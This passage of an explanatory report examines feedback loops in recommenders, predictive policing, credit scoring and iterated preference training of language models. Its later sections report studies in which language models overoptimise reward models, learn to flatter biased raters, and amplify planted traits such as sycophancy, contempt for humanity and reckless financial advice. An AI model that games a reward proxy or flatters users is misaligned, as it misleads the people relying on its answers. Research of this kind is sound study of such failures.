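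Another of their experiments comes closest to testing the feedback loop itself. They stored data separately for two groups of users, one with exploration and one without, and trained a model on each set. Each model therefore learned only from its own group's past, as in the song market with eight histories. They then used both models without exploration, so that the only difference was the data. Users were more satisfied with the model trained on exploratory data, and its lead kept growing over three months.

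The researchers also tested a version of Thompson sampling that replaced the predicted chance of finishing a video with a random draw around that prediction. In a six-week test that split only users, positive interactions with new videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age, and users responded well to 1.25% more topics. The number of satisfied daily users also rose. A test that splits only users can therefore detect some of the benefit of exploration if exploring doesn't worsen recommendations too much.

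### Separating the cost from the value of the data

Meta ran an experiment on its video service Facebook Watch that separated the effect of showing users exploratory videos from the effect of training on the resulting data. In *PIE*, Mahajan, Qu and colleagues (2023) used Thompson sampling to choose unfamiliar creators for each user, and exploratory videos made up about 6% of what those users saw. The researchers trained one model with the resulting data and one without, keeping the amount of training data equal, and compared four groups of users over four weeks. The table shows changes relative to users who saw no exploratory videos and whose model was trained without the exploratory data.

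| Group | Engagement | Strong connections with creators |
|---|---|---|
| Saw exploratory videos, model did not learn from them | −0.53% | +0.55% |
| Saw none, model learned from others' responses | +0.28% | No clear change |
| Saw them, and model learned from them | No clear change | +3.50% |

A strong connection means a user engaged with the same creator several times within a set period. For people who saw the exploratory videos, the better model roughly made up for the downside of seeing them, and people who saw none benefited from the better model without that downside.

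*Online Matching* (Yi, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) describes a YouTube bandit system that takes advantage of that asymmetry. A bandit is a program that learns by balancing exploration against its best current choice. This one uses an upper confidence bound to explore new videos on 1% or 2% of traffic, which it reshuffles often so that the same people don't always get the exploratory recommendations. In the 2% version, engagement fell by 0.19% on the exploring traffic and rose by 0.15% on the rest. Averaged over all traffic, the loss was about 0.004%, roughly a fortieth of the gain. Engagement with new videos rose by 8.33%.

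The system also depends on fast feedback. When Yi and colleagues delayed its updates by an extra 40 minutes, the total reward from explored videos fell by 23%, because the system kept showing weak videos until it learned they were weak. Developers who collect preferences in weekly batches face a longer delay and may need to spread each batch over many uncertain answers.

None of these platform experiments shows whether exploration discovered people's interests or helped to create them. If someone who has never watched basketball sees a few games and starts following a team, the click data look the same whether the interest was already there or the games helped create it. In the theory of degenerate loops, a little exploration can speed up the drift by finding the interests that grow most easily.

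### Choosing which answers to compare

In preference training, the developer explores by choosing which answers people compare. A comparison can have an uncertain outcome and still teach the developer little. Suppose a developer trains ten reward models on the same data. For one pair of answers, all ten predict a 50% chance that people prefer the first answer. For another pair, five predict 90% and five predict 10%, so the average is also 50%. A judgment on the first pair can't distinguish the models, but a single judgment on the second moves the odds from even to nine to one in favor of the five that gave that result a 90% chance. Similarly, a lender learns little from more loans to a group whose repayment rate it already knows well.

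*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of choice with a language model as a simulated human judge. The best method tested was double Thompson sampling, which draws two plausible reward functions and has the judge compare the answers that score highest under each. This concentrates the comparisons on answers that might be the best, rather than on any answer whose score is uncertain. The method reached a given quality with far fewer comparisons than choosing pairs without regard to uncertainty.

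*Exploratory Preference Optimization*, by Xie, Foster and colleagues, also from 2024, builds exploration into the policy. It adds one term to the DPO loss:

$$\alpha\,\log\pi(\tilde y\mid x)$$

Here $\tilde y$ is an answer sampled from the original model, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of exploration. Minimising this term makes the policy less likely to repeat the original model's usual answers. The ordinary DPO loss counteracts this where comparisons have shown those answers to be good, so together they shift the policy towards answers that few comparisons cover. Xie and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the method finds a nearly optimal policy even if the original model rarely gives good answers. Their experiments were preliminary.

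The choice of rival answer also affects how many comparisons are needed. Suppose two new answers score 3 and 4 points above the original model's usual answer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, they beat the usual answer 95% and 98% of the time, and it takes about 560 comparisons with that answer to tell the two apart reliably. When they are compared directly with each other, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 14 comparisons are enough. In 2025, Mingyu Chen and colleagues addressed this problem in *Avoiding exp(Rmax) Scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*. They proved that an exploring method can keep the number of comparisons from growing exponentially with the range of scores.

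*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest reduction in the number of preference labels needed for training. With Google's Gemma models, its method used fewer than 20,000 labels to match conventional training on 200,000. Exploration accounts for only part of this tenfold reduction, because the method also updated the reward model and the policy continuously as labels arrived, while the conventional version trained on a fixed dataset.

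An exploration bonus is useful for collecting comparisons but risky in the model that users get. Suppose two reward models give an answer scores of 1 and 5. An optimistic rule uses the 5 and sends the answer to a person to judge, which soon reveals any error. A deployed policy trained on the same score would give users that answer unchecked, which risks overoptimisation. A developer can avoid this by using the higher score to choose comparisons and a cautious one to choose what to release. Paid annotators, rather than users, then see most of the strange answers, which matters when the prompts concern health or money.

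More efficient comparisons don't correct a biased judge. Suppose the model in the earlier example, which flatters in 98% of its answers, is judged by raters who prefer flattery 60% of the time. Among 1,000 random pairs, only about 40 contain one flattering and one plain answer. That leaves a margin of error of 15 points, so the developer can't be sure that raters prefer flattery. With 500 mixed pairs, the margin is about 4 points. The reward model then estimates the raters' preference much more precisely, and training on it will favour flattery more reliably. Reducing the flattery requires a different judge or a different target, such as a check on factual accuracy.

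New comparisons also cannot recover people's earlier tastes once those tastes have shifted. To detect the shift, a developer needs judgements of the same pairs from before the loop began, or from people who have used the model only a little.

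## Records and audits of deployed policing, credit and recommendation systems

Police forces and lenders rarely run experiments like these, so most of what outsiders know about deployed systems comes from audits of records. But records of who got more patrols or fewer loans may show only a bias that was there from the start, not a feedback loop that developed over time. To demonstrate a loop, an auditor has to show that decisions affected the data and that the data then affected later decisions.

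### Forecasts on an unsecured server

Comparing a system's output with public data about the places it singles out requires less access than any other kind of audit. The Markup did this in 2021 with 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 US police and sheriff's departments. The news site Gizmodo had found the predictions on an unsecured server. The reporters ranked census block groups (neighbourhoods of roughly 600 to 3,000 people) by their number of predictions. In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, Black or Latino residents made up a larger share of the most-targeted neighbourhoods than of the jurisdiction as a whole. In 27, the same was true of low-income households. The pattern was widespread but weak, with a median correlation of 0.16 between a neighbourhood's predictions and its Black population. In some jurisdictions that did not fit the pattern, many predictions fell on shopping-centre car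 parks in affluent areas.

PredPol's chief executive replied that these neighbourhoods got more predictions because their residents reported more crime. This claim can't be tested with the audit's data, which include no measure of crime independent of the police. In all 11 departments that supplied detailed arrest data, the most-targeted neighbourhoods had more arrests per head than the rest of the jurisdiction, but either more crime or heavier policing could explain that.

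The data showed that some departments used the software to predict drug crime, against the company's advice. Piscataway, New Jersey, received nearly 9,600 drug-related predictions. Like the Oakland drug records, these predictions are especially prone to feedback loops.

The Markup's investigation did not establish whether a feedback loop occurred. It added up each neighbourhood's predictions over the whole period, up to three years, so its results don't show whether the targeting became more uneven over time. It also looked for a link between predictions and police action, and found that arrest rates in predicted areas were about the same on days with and without a prediction. Officers may have ignored the predictions. To check, the reporters asked departments for records of when officers visited the predicted places, but only two supplied any, and one of those sent only two days' worth.

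### A city that ignored its forecasts

The other department was in Plainfield, New Jersey. Its logs contained so few visits that the reporters first assumed the data were incomplete. Officials explained that the department had bought the software but rarely, if ever, used it to direct patrols. Plainfield was therefore an unusually good test of the software's accuracy, because the predictions could hardly have led patrols to prevent the predicted crimes.

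The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compares 23,631 predictions from 2018 with the city's crime reports. Each prediction was for one type of crime in a box about 500 feet square during a shift of just under 12 hours. The reporters enlarged the boxes slightly to allow for imprecise addresses.

| Type of crime | Predictions | Predictions that came true | Reported crimes that were predicted |
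|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery or aggravated assault | 5,722 | 0.6% | 20 of 139 |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 0.1% | 8 of 116 |

These success rates are low partly because most blocks have no burglary on most nights, so almost any forecast for one block and one shift will be wrong. A fairer test compares the share of crimes predicted with the share of the city covered. Plainfield covers about six square miles. By a rough calculation, which The Markup doesn't make, the robbery and assault boxes covered at most 2% of the city at any one time and predicted 14% of those crimes. The burglary boxes covered nearly 4% and predicted 7%, although with only eight matches that could be luck. The Markup's description of the software as slightly better than throwing darts at a map is fair for burglary but too harsh for robbery and assault.

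Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because crime clusters in a few places. In Seattle, according to a study The Markup cites, half of all reported incidents over 14 years happened on 4.5% of the blocks. An officer with a map of last year's robberies might have done as well as the software, but nobody tested that in Plainfield.

The department didn't act on the forecasts, so they couldn't have created a feedback loop. In a city that did act on them, a hit rate like this could be misleading. If patrols go where the software predicts crime and record more of it there, more predictions appear to come true. A runaway loop would therefore look like improving accuracy to anyone who checked the forecasts only against police records.

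### People on Chicago's list and people who nearly were

Individual records let an auditor compare people a system singled out with similar people it didn't. In March 2013, Chicago's police department put 426 people on its Strategic Subject List. The first version of the model predicted who would be murdered, based on how often a person had been arrested with someone who was later killed or with one of that victim's associates. District commanders received the names with little guidance on what to do about them.

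Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, a study from the RAND Corporation, found comparable people who were not on the list. Such people existed because police headquarters used its discretion in choosing names and because a score high enough for the list in one district wasn't always high enough in another. The researchers estimated each person's chance $p$ of being listed and gave every unlisted person the weight

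$$w=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An unlisted person with a 75% chance of being listed therefore counts three times, and one with a 20% chance counts as a quarter of a person. This weighting made the unlisted group resemble the listed one, but it reduced the effective sample size from 17,754 candidates for comparison to 273.

Over the following year, people on the list were about as likely to be shot or killed as the comparison group, but 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. That estimate is based on nine arrests among listed people and five in the comparison group, and it was the only significant result among five outcomes. Listed people also had more recorded contact with the police, but the extra contact didn't explain the arrests. The department's explanation was that officers looked through the list for possible suspects after a shooting.

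If so, the list may have helped solve shootings, as Saunders and colleagues think possible, or it may have directed suspicion at people because they were on it. Weighting also can't rule out that headquarters picked names partly on intelligence the researchers didn't have, in which case the listed people may have been more dangerous to begin with.

The study offers some evidence that the list led to arrests, which is one half of a feedback loop. In the other half, arrests would affect later scores. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) describes how that could happen. The department scored everyone arrested in the previous four years but gave no score to gunshot victims with no arrests. Later versions of the model counted arrests for violence and weapons, even if no conviction followed. An arrest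 prompted by the list could therefore raise the same person's next score.

But nobody observed the two halves of the feedback loop working together. The department didn't update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so new arrests couldn't affect them in that period. The RAND study also covered only the first version of the program. Fortune (2016) reported that when the study came out, the police replied that the program had since "evolved greatly". According to the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General, neither the department nor RAND evaluated versions 2 to 5. The department ended the program in November 2019.

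### Points for being stopped

Official reviewers can see formulas and logs that outsiders can't. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) describes how the LASER program scored and ranked "chronic offenders". People got five points for being in a gang, five for being on parole or probation, and further points for violent crime and guns. They also got one point for every "quality police contact" in the past two years, so five contacts added as much as an arrest for a violent crime. This made a feedback loop possible, because officers received bulletins about the highest scorers and could seek them out and stop them, which could raise their scores further.

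Department staff said that only contacts involving a gun counted, but the reviewers found no written definition. Most people with detailed scores had fewer than five such contacts, though several had between 20 and 45. Of the eight police areas that the reviewers visited, five chose people on informal referrals and two didn't use the points. Officers who went looking for someone on the list usually failed to find them. Any loop was therefore probably weaker in practice than the program's design implied. The database also lacked the dates on which people joined or left the list, so nobody could check whether stops became more frequent after a person was listed.

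The same review examined PredPol and found basic problems with the data. The department had two systems for measuring how long officers spent in predicted boxes. For 2018, the two systems recorded 3,877 and 901 hours in one area, and 9 and 373 hours in another. In January 2019, 74% of the 24,247 logged visits lasted less than a minute, and the most-visited box contained a police building. The reviewers drew no firm conclusion about the effect on crime. Such short visits gave officers little time to discover extra crime, which would weaken any feedback loop.

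Police buildings can distort crime data as well as patrol data. *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report from the US association of criminal defence lawyers (NACDL), describes how police in Hagerstown cancelled their predictive policing software in 2018 after a study found that crimes reported at a police station had skewed its predictions.

Los Angeles suspended the chronic-offender database in August 2018, during the review, and proposed to stop counting police contacts. It dropped PredPol in April 2020. In a memo quoted by BuzzFeed News, the police chief attributed this to the pandemic's effect on the budget, not to activists' concerns. New Orleans and Oakland banned predictive policing over the following year, and PredPol, since renamed Geolitica, planned to close at the end of 2023. By then, no audit had traced a complete loop from forecasts through patrols to later forecasts.

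### Guessing how rejected applicants would have repaid

Lenders try to correct for selective labels with reject inference, which estimates whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The crudest method counts every rejected applicant as a defaulter. Other methods assign them the repayment rate of similar approved applicants, perhaps lowered, or give extra weight to approved applicants who resemble the rejected ones.

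The trouble is that the lender's own records can't show which method is right. Take a set of applicants who look identical in the data, and suppose that loan officers approve a share $a$ of them. The overall repayment rate is

$$r = a\,r_{\text{approved}} + (1-a)\,r_{\text{rejected}}$$

and the lender never observes $r_{\text{rejected}}$. If officers approve 600 out of 1,000 and 90% of those repay, the true rate for the whole set could be anything from 54% to 94%. Should the lender assume that the other 400 are just as reliable, it gets 90%. If it suspects that the officers had good reasons and assumes 60%, it gets 78%. With a break-even point of 80%, the first assumption favours approving everyone in the set and the second doesn't, yet both fit the records perfectly. With a strict cut-off, nobody below it gets a loan and the possible range is 0 to 100%.

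Hand and Henley concluded in *Can Reject Inference Ever Work?* (1993) that reliably inferring how rejected applicants would have repaid requires extra assumptions or extra information. Credit bureau records can provide some of that information by showing how rejected applicants repaid other lenders. But applicants who found a loan elsewhere are probably safer than those who didn't, and their loans may have had different terms.

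Researchers disagree about how much the missing outcomes matter. Crook and Banasik (2004), in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, used data from a lender that had accepted almost everyone, so they could hide some outcomes and measure the effect on the model. Even when they treated a large share of applicants as rejected, a model trained only on the rest had modest room for improvement. This result is reassuring about a single round of training, but it is weak evidence about a lender that retrains repeatedly on its own approvals, as in the example of the 900 creditworthy applicants who never got a loan.

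### Thin credit files

A lender can also know less about some applicants before it makes any decision. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that widely used US credit scores are noisier indicators of default for historically under-served groups. This was mainly because their credit reports often contain little information (a "thin file"), rather than because the scoring model fits these groups poorly.

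Noise can exclude people even if the scores are right on average. Suppose that in each of two groups, half the members have a 95% chance of repaying and half have a 55% chance, and that the lender requires 80%. In the group with full credit files, the lender can tell the two halves apart and approves the safer one. In the group with empty files, everyone looks like the average, 75%, and the lender approves nobody. The two groups are equally creditworthy. (If the lender required only 70%, the empty files would get everyone approved, including the riskier half.)

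Blattner and Nelson estimate that making credit scores equally precise across groups would remove about half of the disparities in approval rates and misallocated credit that disadvantaged groups face. Their estimate comes from an economic model of the US mortgage market, so it depends on the model's assumptions about how lenders would respond.

Thin credit files could sustain themselves, since a person who can't borrow builds no record of repayment. In the South African experiment, marginal applicants whom the computer picked for approval were later more likely to have a credit score, which supports one link in this loop. Blattner and Nelson measured a disparity in information, but they did not show that it widens with each round of lending. Retraining the scoring model would do little to reduce that disparity, because the lender needs more information about the applicants, such as their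 record of paying rent.

### Test accounts, donated histories and counterfactual bots

Recommenders are easier to audit from outside because anyone can open an account on a video site. Haroon and colleagues (2023) ran 100,000 automated accounts on YouTube for *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation System for Ideologically Congenial, Extreme, and Problematic Recommendations*. Each account watched videos with a particular political slant and then followed the recommendations. YouTube tended to recommend videos that matched a partisan account's slant, and for right-leaning accounts this tendency grew as they watched more. The recommendations didn't become meaningfully more extreme. The share of recommendations from channels the researchers classed as problematic rose, but never above 2.5%.

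This audit tests how a recommender responds to a viewing history, which is half of the feedback loop. The researchers had to script the other half, the viewer's response to recommendations. Their accounts clicked on what YouTube offered, whereas a person might get bored, search for something else or close the page.

Browsing data donated by volunteers records the choices of real users. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, collected reports of videos that volunteers wished they hadn't watched, and announced in 2021 that 71% of them had come from YouTube's recommendations. YouTube has said that recommendations account for about 70% of all viewing time, so the 71% figure alone is little evidence that recommended videos are worse than others. Mozilla's comparison with search is more informative. Volunteers were 40% more likely to regret a recommended video than one they had searched for.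 But people who search usually know what they want, and these volunteers chose both to take part and what to report.

Annie Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) avoided the second problem by recording what 1,181 people watched and what YouTube recommended to them. They found that most views of extremist channels came from a small group who already held strong racial and gender resentments. These viewers often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites, and YouTube rarely recommended such channels to people who didn't subscribe. This suggests that viewers' own choices mattered, but the study doesn't show what they would have watched without recommendations.

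Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) designed "counterfactual bots" to separate the effect of users' choices from the effect of YouTube's recommendations, using the viewing histories of nearly 88,000 people. Several bots begin by watching the same videos as one real person, so that YouTube treats them alike. One bot then continues with the videos that the person watched next, while the others pick from the recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the next suggested video. Comparing what the first bot and the others watch gives an estimate of the algorithm's influence.

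On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan content than the real people did, and the difference was largest for the heaviest partisan viewers. In a second test, bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos. The recommendations beside each video stopped reflecting the old preference after about 30 videos, while the home page changed more gradually.

These results suggest that YouTube's algorithm, at least since the company's 2019 changes, doesn't drive most partisan viewing. They seem to conflict with the experiment on X, where seven weeks of an algorithmic feed shifted political views. This may be partly because people on X started following new accounts, while the bots didn't subscribe to any channels.

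However, if years of recommendations had already made someone more partisan, the method would attribute that person's later viewing to their own choice. So it can measure the effect of current recommendations, but not a feedback loop that has already changed the viewer.

### The data a real test would need

An auditor can't distinguish a feedback loop from a lasting bias using data from a single date. Suppose that in each of two cities, district A has half the crime but gets 60% of the patrols. That share has been 60% for years in the first city, while in the second it was 50% two years ago and 55% last year. Only the second city might have a growing loop, and even there, patrols may have increased because crime in district A rose for a while before falling back. To tell these explanations apart, an auditor needs dated records of the decisions, the probability the system assigned to each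 possible decision, and outcomes recorded by someone the system doesn't direct.

| Needed | Patrols | Loans | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated decisions | Forecasts, and where officers actually went | All applications, scores and cut-offs, including rejections | Everything shown to each user, clicked or not |
| Chance of each decision | The odds in a lottery between districts | The share of low scorers approved at random | The probability of showing each item |
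| Independent outcomes | Surveys of crime victims | Repayment of loans from other lenders | Surveys of users, and their behaviour on other sites |

The middle row is usually missing because most systems select whatever ranks highest. A police force could supply it by choosing some of its patrols at random. If forecasts for the randomly patrolled boxes later rose above those for similar boxes, while victim surveys showed no difference in crime, that would demonstrate a loop in which patrols produce records and those records raise forecasts. The auditor would also need to know which version of the model made each decision, because a change of software could otherwise be mistaken for feedback.

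### What the law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and address any such loops with suitable measures. The high-risk category includes credit scoring of individuals and several police tools for assessing them. It doesn't list forecasts of where crime will happen or ordinary video recommendations, and a chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because its developers retrain it on users' preferences.

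The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for this duty to take effect. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying it, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Whether the duty binds lenders in late 2026 depends on what happens to that proposal.

Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban doesn't cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. The word "solely" could also allow a list that officers review. The first Chicago model would have fallen outside the ban because it predicted who would be a victim. Forecasts of where crime will happen, such as PredPol's, are generally outside it too.

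The main law for recommenders is the EU's Digital Services Act. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services every year, including those from their recommender systems, and pay for an annual independent audit. They must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Since 29 October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data to study these risks. This data could include records of what a platform showed its users. Researchers already had a right to study public data, which the European Commission has begun to enforce. In December 2025 it fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing that research.

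Such access could fill in much of the recommendation column in the table. But the Act doesn't specifically require platforms to record the probability of showing each item or to choose some recommendations at random, and researchers can't request this data from a platform that never created it.

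## Repeated training experiments on language models

Researchers who train a model themselves have all the records that auditors of deployed systems lack, but so far they have mostly worked with small models.

The experiments' results seem to conflict. In one experiment, repeated rounds corrected a reward model's errors, while in another they steadily strengthened planted traits. The reasons are easier to see after looking at simpler loops that don't use preferences, in which each model learns to imitate the last one.

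### Models that copy their own output

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) worked out when training on model-generated data amplifies a bias. Suppose a dataset contains photos of health workers who could be either doctors or nurses, and two-thirds of the labels are "nurse". A model that always gives the most probable label will label everyone in new photos a nurse. If adding those photos doubles the size of the dataset, the share of "nurse" labels rises to 83%. A model that picks labels at random, in proportion to their probability, keeps the share at 67%.

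Let $\delta$ be the most by which a model's bias can exceed the bias in its training data, and suppose that each round adds $m$ human-made examples and $k$ model-made ones. In the long run, the new data outweigh the original data, so a fraction $k/(m+k)$ of any excess bias passes to the next model. The excess $e$ therefore can't grow beyond the level at which

$$e=\delta+\frac{k}{m+k}\,e,\qquad\text{so}\qquad e=\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

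If $\delta$ is 2 percentage points, the limit is 10 points when the model makes 80% of the new data and 4 points when it makes half.

An image classifier that exaggerated very little stayed close to the truth. The share of images it labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 points in 90 rounds, although it supplied 80% of the new labels. Another model exaggerated a lot from the start. For activities in which 70% of the people in the dataset were women, its first version predicted women 90% of the time, and this rose to 97% after 16 rounds.

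Taori and Hashimoto also retrained GPT-2, an early language model, for 12 rounds. The average number of quotation marks per passage, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 when the model generated text by random sampling, and from 2.5 to 5.7 when it searched for the most probable text.

Chatbots usually write by random sampling, so training a model only to imitate another's text should leave a trait roughly constant. The experiments in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* largely confirm this. The researchers trained models to show one of seven traits: sycophancy, hopelessness, contempt for humanity, superstitious optimism, a mystical "bliss", a habit of giving reckless financial advice, and pessimism about NVIDIA's shares. They then trained each new model on text written by the previous one. GPT-4o-mini scored the trait from 1 to 100 on answers to 12 questions, and the researchers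 counted a trait as amplified if its score rose by at least 15 points in the fourth cycle or later.

When the models wrote free-form documents, only 12 of 270 trials met that standard. The count may miss some growth, because a trait that starts near the top of the scale can't rise by 15 points. The 270 trials covered three of the traits and four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. When the models learned from chat answers instead, traits mostly persisted or faded. In one series, the bliss persisted for 20 cycles without growing.

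The rare cases of amplification were also fragile. In one, superstitious optimism grew when the researchers planted it with 24 examples but faded when they used 26. They also reran several of the chat settings that had produced amplification, changing only the random choices. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 reruns that kept the same first model, but in only 1 of 170 when they retrained that model too. When traits grew, the text often broke down, in one case into little but emojis.

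### When one group supplies less data

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, added a sampling loop, in which a model serves one group poorly and that group then supplies less data. In their main test, models continued news articles. Over three rounds, they cut the share of left-leaning articles among the prompts from 40% to 22%. A classifier then judged the political slant of each model's continuations of 1,000 test articles, half from each side.

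They ran two versions of the loop, one that kept training the latest model and one that restarted from the base model each round. They also trained control models on real articles with the same changing mix. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) explains that without such a control, comparing a later model with the first one would not separate the effect of model-made text from the effect of any further training. The table shows the share of right-leaning continuations from Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

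| Training text | At the start | After three rounds, continuing from the latest model | After three rounds, restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real articles | 55.9% | 59.8% | 60.9% |
| The model's own continuations | 55.9% | 71.4% | 64.9% |

When training continued from the latest model, the model's own text added nearly 12 points to the slant. With restarts, it added four points, which could be due to chance. Some of the rise may also be measurement error, because the quality of the text fell and the classifier was trained on articles written by people.

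The decline in left-leaning prompts seems to have contributed little to the rise in the right-leaning share. In a test with the older Llama 2 7B, that share rose from 58.0% to 74.0% when left-leaning prompts became scarcer, and to 74.6% when the proportion of left-leaning prompts stayed fixed. The researchers set the decline in advance, so the experiment doesn't test whether poor service would drive users away.

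In a separate test on mathematics problems, the gap in accuracy between easy and hard problems shrank over five rounds, but overall accuracy also fell, so the models must have got worse at the easy problems. An audit that measured only the gap between groups would have missed this decline.

Keeping the data from all earlier rounds usually slowed the changes. In a test of whether models favoured factual over creative writing, keeping the data held the bias close to the level reached with real data. On the news task, it slowed the growth of the slant in a smaller model but didn't reverse it, and it didn't reduce the slant in Llama 2 when training continued from the latest version.

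### Four rounds with a fixed judge

The experiments so far use simulated human feedback. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the full loop of preference training for four rounds. The policy, the model being trained, had 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In each round it wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a set of tasks for simulating human feedback. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, used in place of people, picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers then fitted a small reward model to these choices and trained the policy to score well on it.

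The large model defined true quality, so comparing its scores with the small model's measured overoptimisation directly. Nearly every design was repeated eight times with different random choices.

After one round of data collection, the policy improved at first and then got worse. Once its KL divergence from the original model passed about 200, the large model's average score fell sharply and ended below zero. At the maximum answer length of 256 tokens (words or parts of words), a divergence of 200 means the trained policy makes each token of its own answers about 2.2 times as probable, on average, as the original model does. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept positive scores even at that divergence. The gap between the two reward models' scores narrowed with each round, but most designs gained little after the third, and some overoptimisation remained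 after the fourth.

The best design trained each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far. Its advantage was clearest at divergences between 50 and 200. Much of that advantage probably came from having more data, since by the fourth round this reward model had four times as many comparisons. When Wolf and colleagues kept the total constant by taking a sample from every round, the result was only slightly better than using the latest comparisons alone. But the latest comparisons alone did much better than the same number from the first round. So judging the trained policy's own answers helps even without more labels, as Anthropic also found in an early test with crowdworkers.

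Combining reward models from different rounds gave no clear benefit when each model had 70 million parameters. When each had 160 million, by the fourth round averaging their scores or using the lowest score gave results close to those from pooling the data.

The starting point of each round's policy mattered as well:

| Starting point | Result over four rounds |
|---|---|
| The original model | The least overoptimisation |
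| A blend of the latest policy's weights and its own starting weights | Steady improvement on average, but no recovery in badly overoptimised runs |
| The latest policy | Overoptimisation again in the second round, and average scores no higher than zero in the third and fourth |

The anchor model changed along with the starting point, but this can hardly explain the results. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.0001, so even a divergence of 200 lowered the policy's reward by only 0.02 points. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety. After long training, the latest policy gave such uniform answers that further training had little variation to learn from, even though the reward model had improved.

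Repeated preference training is a case of performative prediction, since each reward model shapes the answers on which developers train the next. But a small change in the reward model can greatly change the policy trained on it, so the conditions that guarantee convergence generally don't hold. The improvement measured over four rounds might therefore not continue over forty.

The scores also have no natural unit, so they rank the designs but don't show how much better a person would find the answers. And because the large model's judgement is treated as the truth, answers that match its biases score higher. If the large model preferred flattering answers, a loop that learned to flatter would appear to have corrected its errors.

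### Preferences that always favour the latest model

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* also tested DPO, with very different results. The researchers planted four of the traits, one at a time, in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters. For each preference pair, they then took one answer from the latest model and one from the original model, and always marked the latest model's answer as preferred, without any person or machine comparing the two.

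When each cycle continued from the latest model, superstitious optimism and bliss grew strongly across a wide range of settings, in some runs to the top of the scale. Contempt for humanity grew moderately. The habit of giving reckless advice barely grew, although more training might have changed that. GPT-4o-mini usually still rated the answers as coherent, but in one closely examined series, the average sentence had become very short by the fourth cycle. A quality check based only on coherence ratings could miss this change.

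Traits also grew when the rejected answers came from the model of two cycles earlier instead of the original model. If the newer of the two models being compared shows slightly more of a trait, DPO pushes the next model further in the same direction.

Restarting each cycle from the original model mostly prevented this. A trait grew in only one restarted configuration, which used more pairs and kept the learning rate high, and the growth stopped after the second cycle.

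A calculation that the paper doesn't make suggests that restarting worked partly because each cycle was short. If $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi_{j-1}$ the latest one, these labels amount to a reward of $\log(\pi_{j-1}/\pi_0)$, and the exact solution for the next model is

$$\pi_j\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{anchor}}\left(\frac{\pi_{j-1}}{\pi_0}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose that the original model shows a trait in 50% of its answers and the latest model in 55%. With $\beta=0.4$, the strongest penalty tested, the next model would show it in 67% of answers if training continued from the latest model. If each cycle restarted from the original model instead, the share would still rise, to 62% and then to 78% one cycle later. In the earlier theory, a fixed anchor model stopped the growth because the reward never changed, but here the reward grows along with the trait.

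The actual training stopped far short of the exact solution. The main tests used at most 160 pairs per cycle in batches of two, or 80 small updates. The change from short cycles can add up if each cycle continues from the last, while a restart discards most of that change. Developers who train much longer in each round might therefore get less protection from restarting than these results suggest.

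More importantly, real preferences may not behave like these labels. People who liked a little optimism might tire of a lot of it and start to reject the newer answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined agreement with users in three sets of real preference data. Preferred answers were somewhat more agreeable on average, but ties were common. The difference varied in size between datasets and was often largest where agreement was appropriate. A rule that the latest model always wins is therefore closer to a worst case than to typical human judgements.

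### Why one loop corrects errors and another amplifies traits

The results could differ because of what decides the winner of each comparison, whether the model's weights carry over to the next round, and whether developers keep old comparisons. The table also includes a small DPO test by Wang and colleagues, in which a gibberish detector chose the better news continuation.

| Loop | What decides the winner | Weights carry over? | Old comparisons kept? | Result |
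|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues, best design | A fixed judging model | No | All | Errors shrank |
| Wolf and colleagues, continuing from the latest policy | A fixed judging model | Yes | A sample | Early errors persisted |
| *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, continuing | The latest model always wins | Yes | None | Traits grew, one of them barely |
| *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, restarting | The latest model always wins | No | None | Traits mostly didn't grow |
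| Wang and colleagues, DPO | A fixed gibberish detector | Tested both ways | None | Political slant didn't grow |

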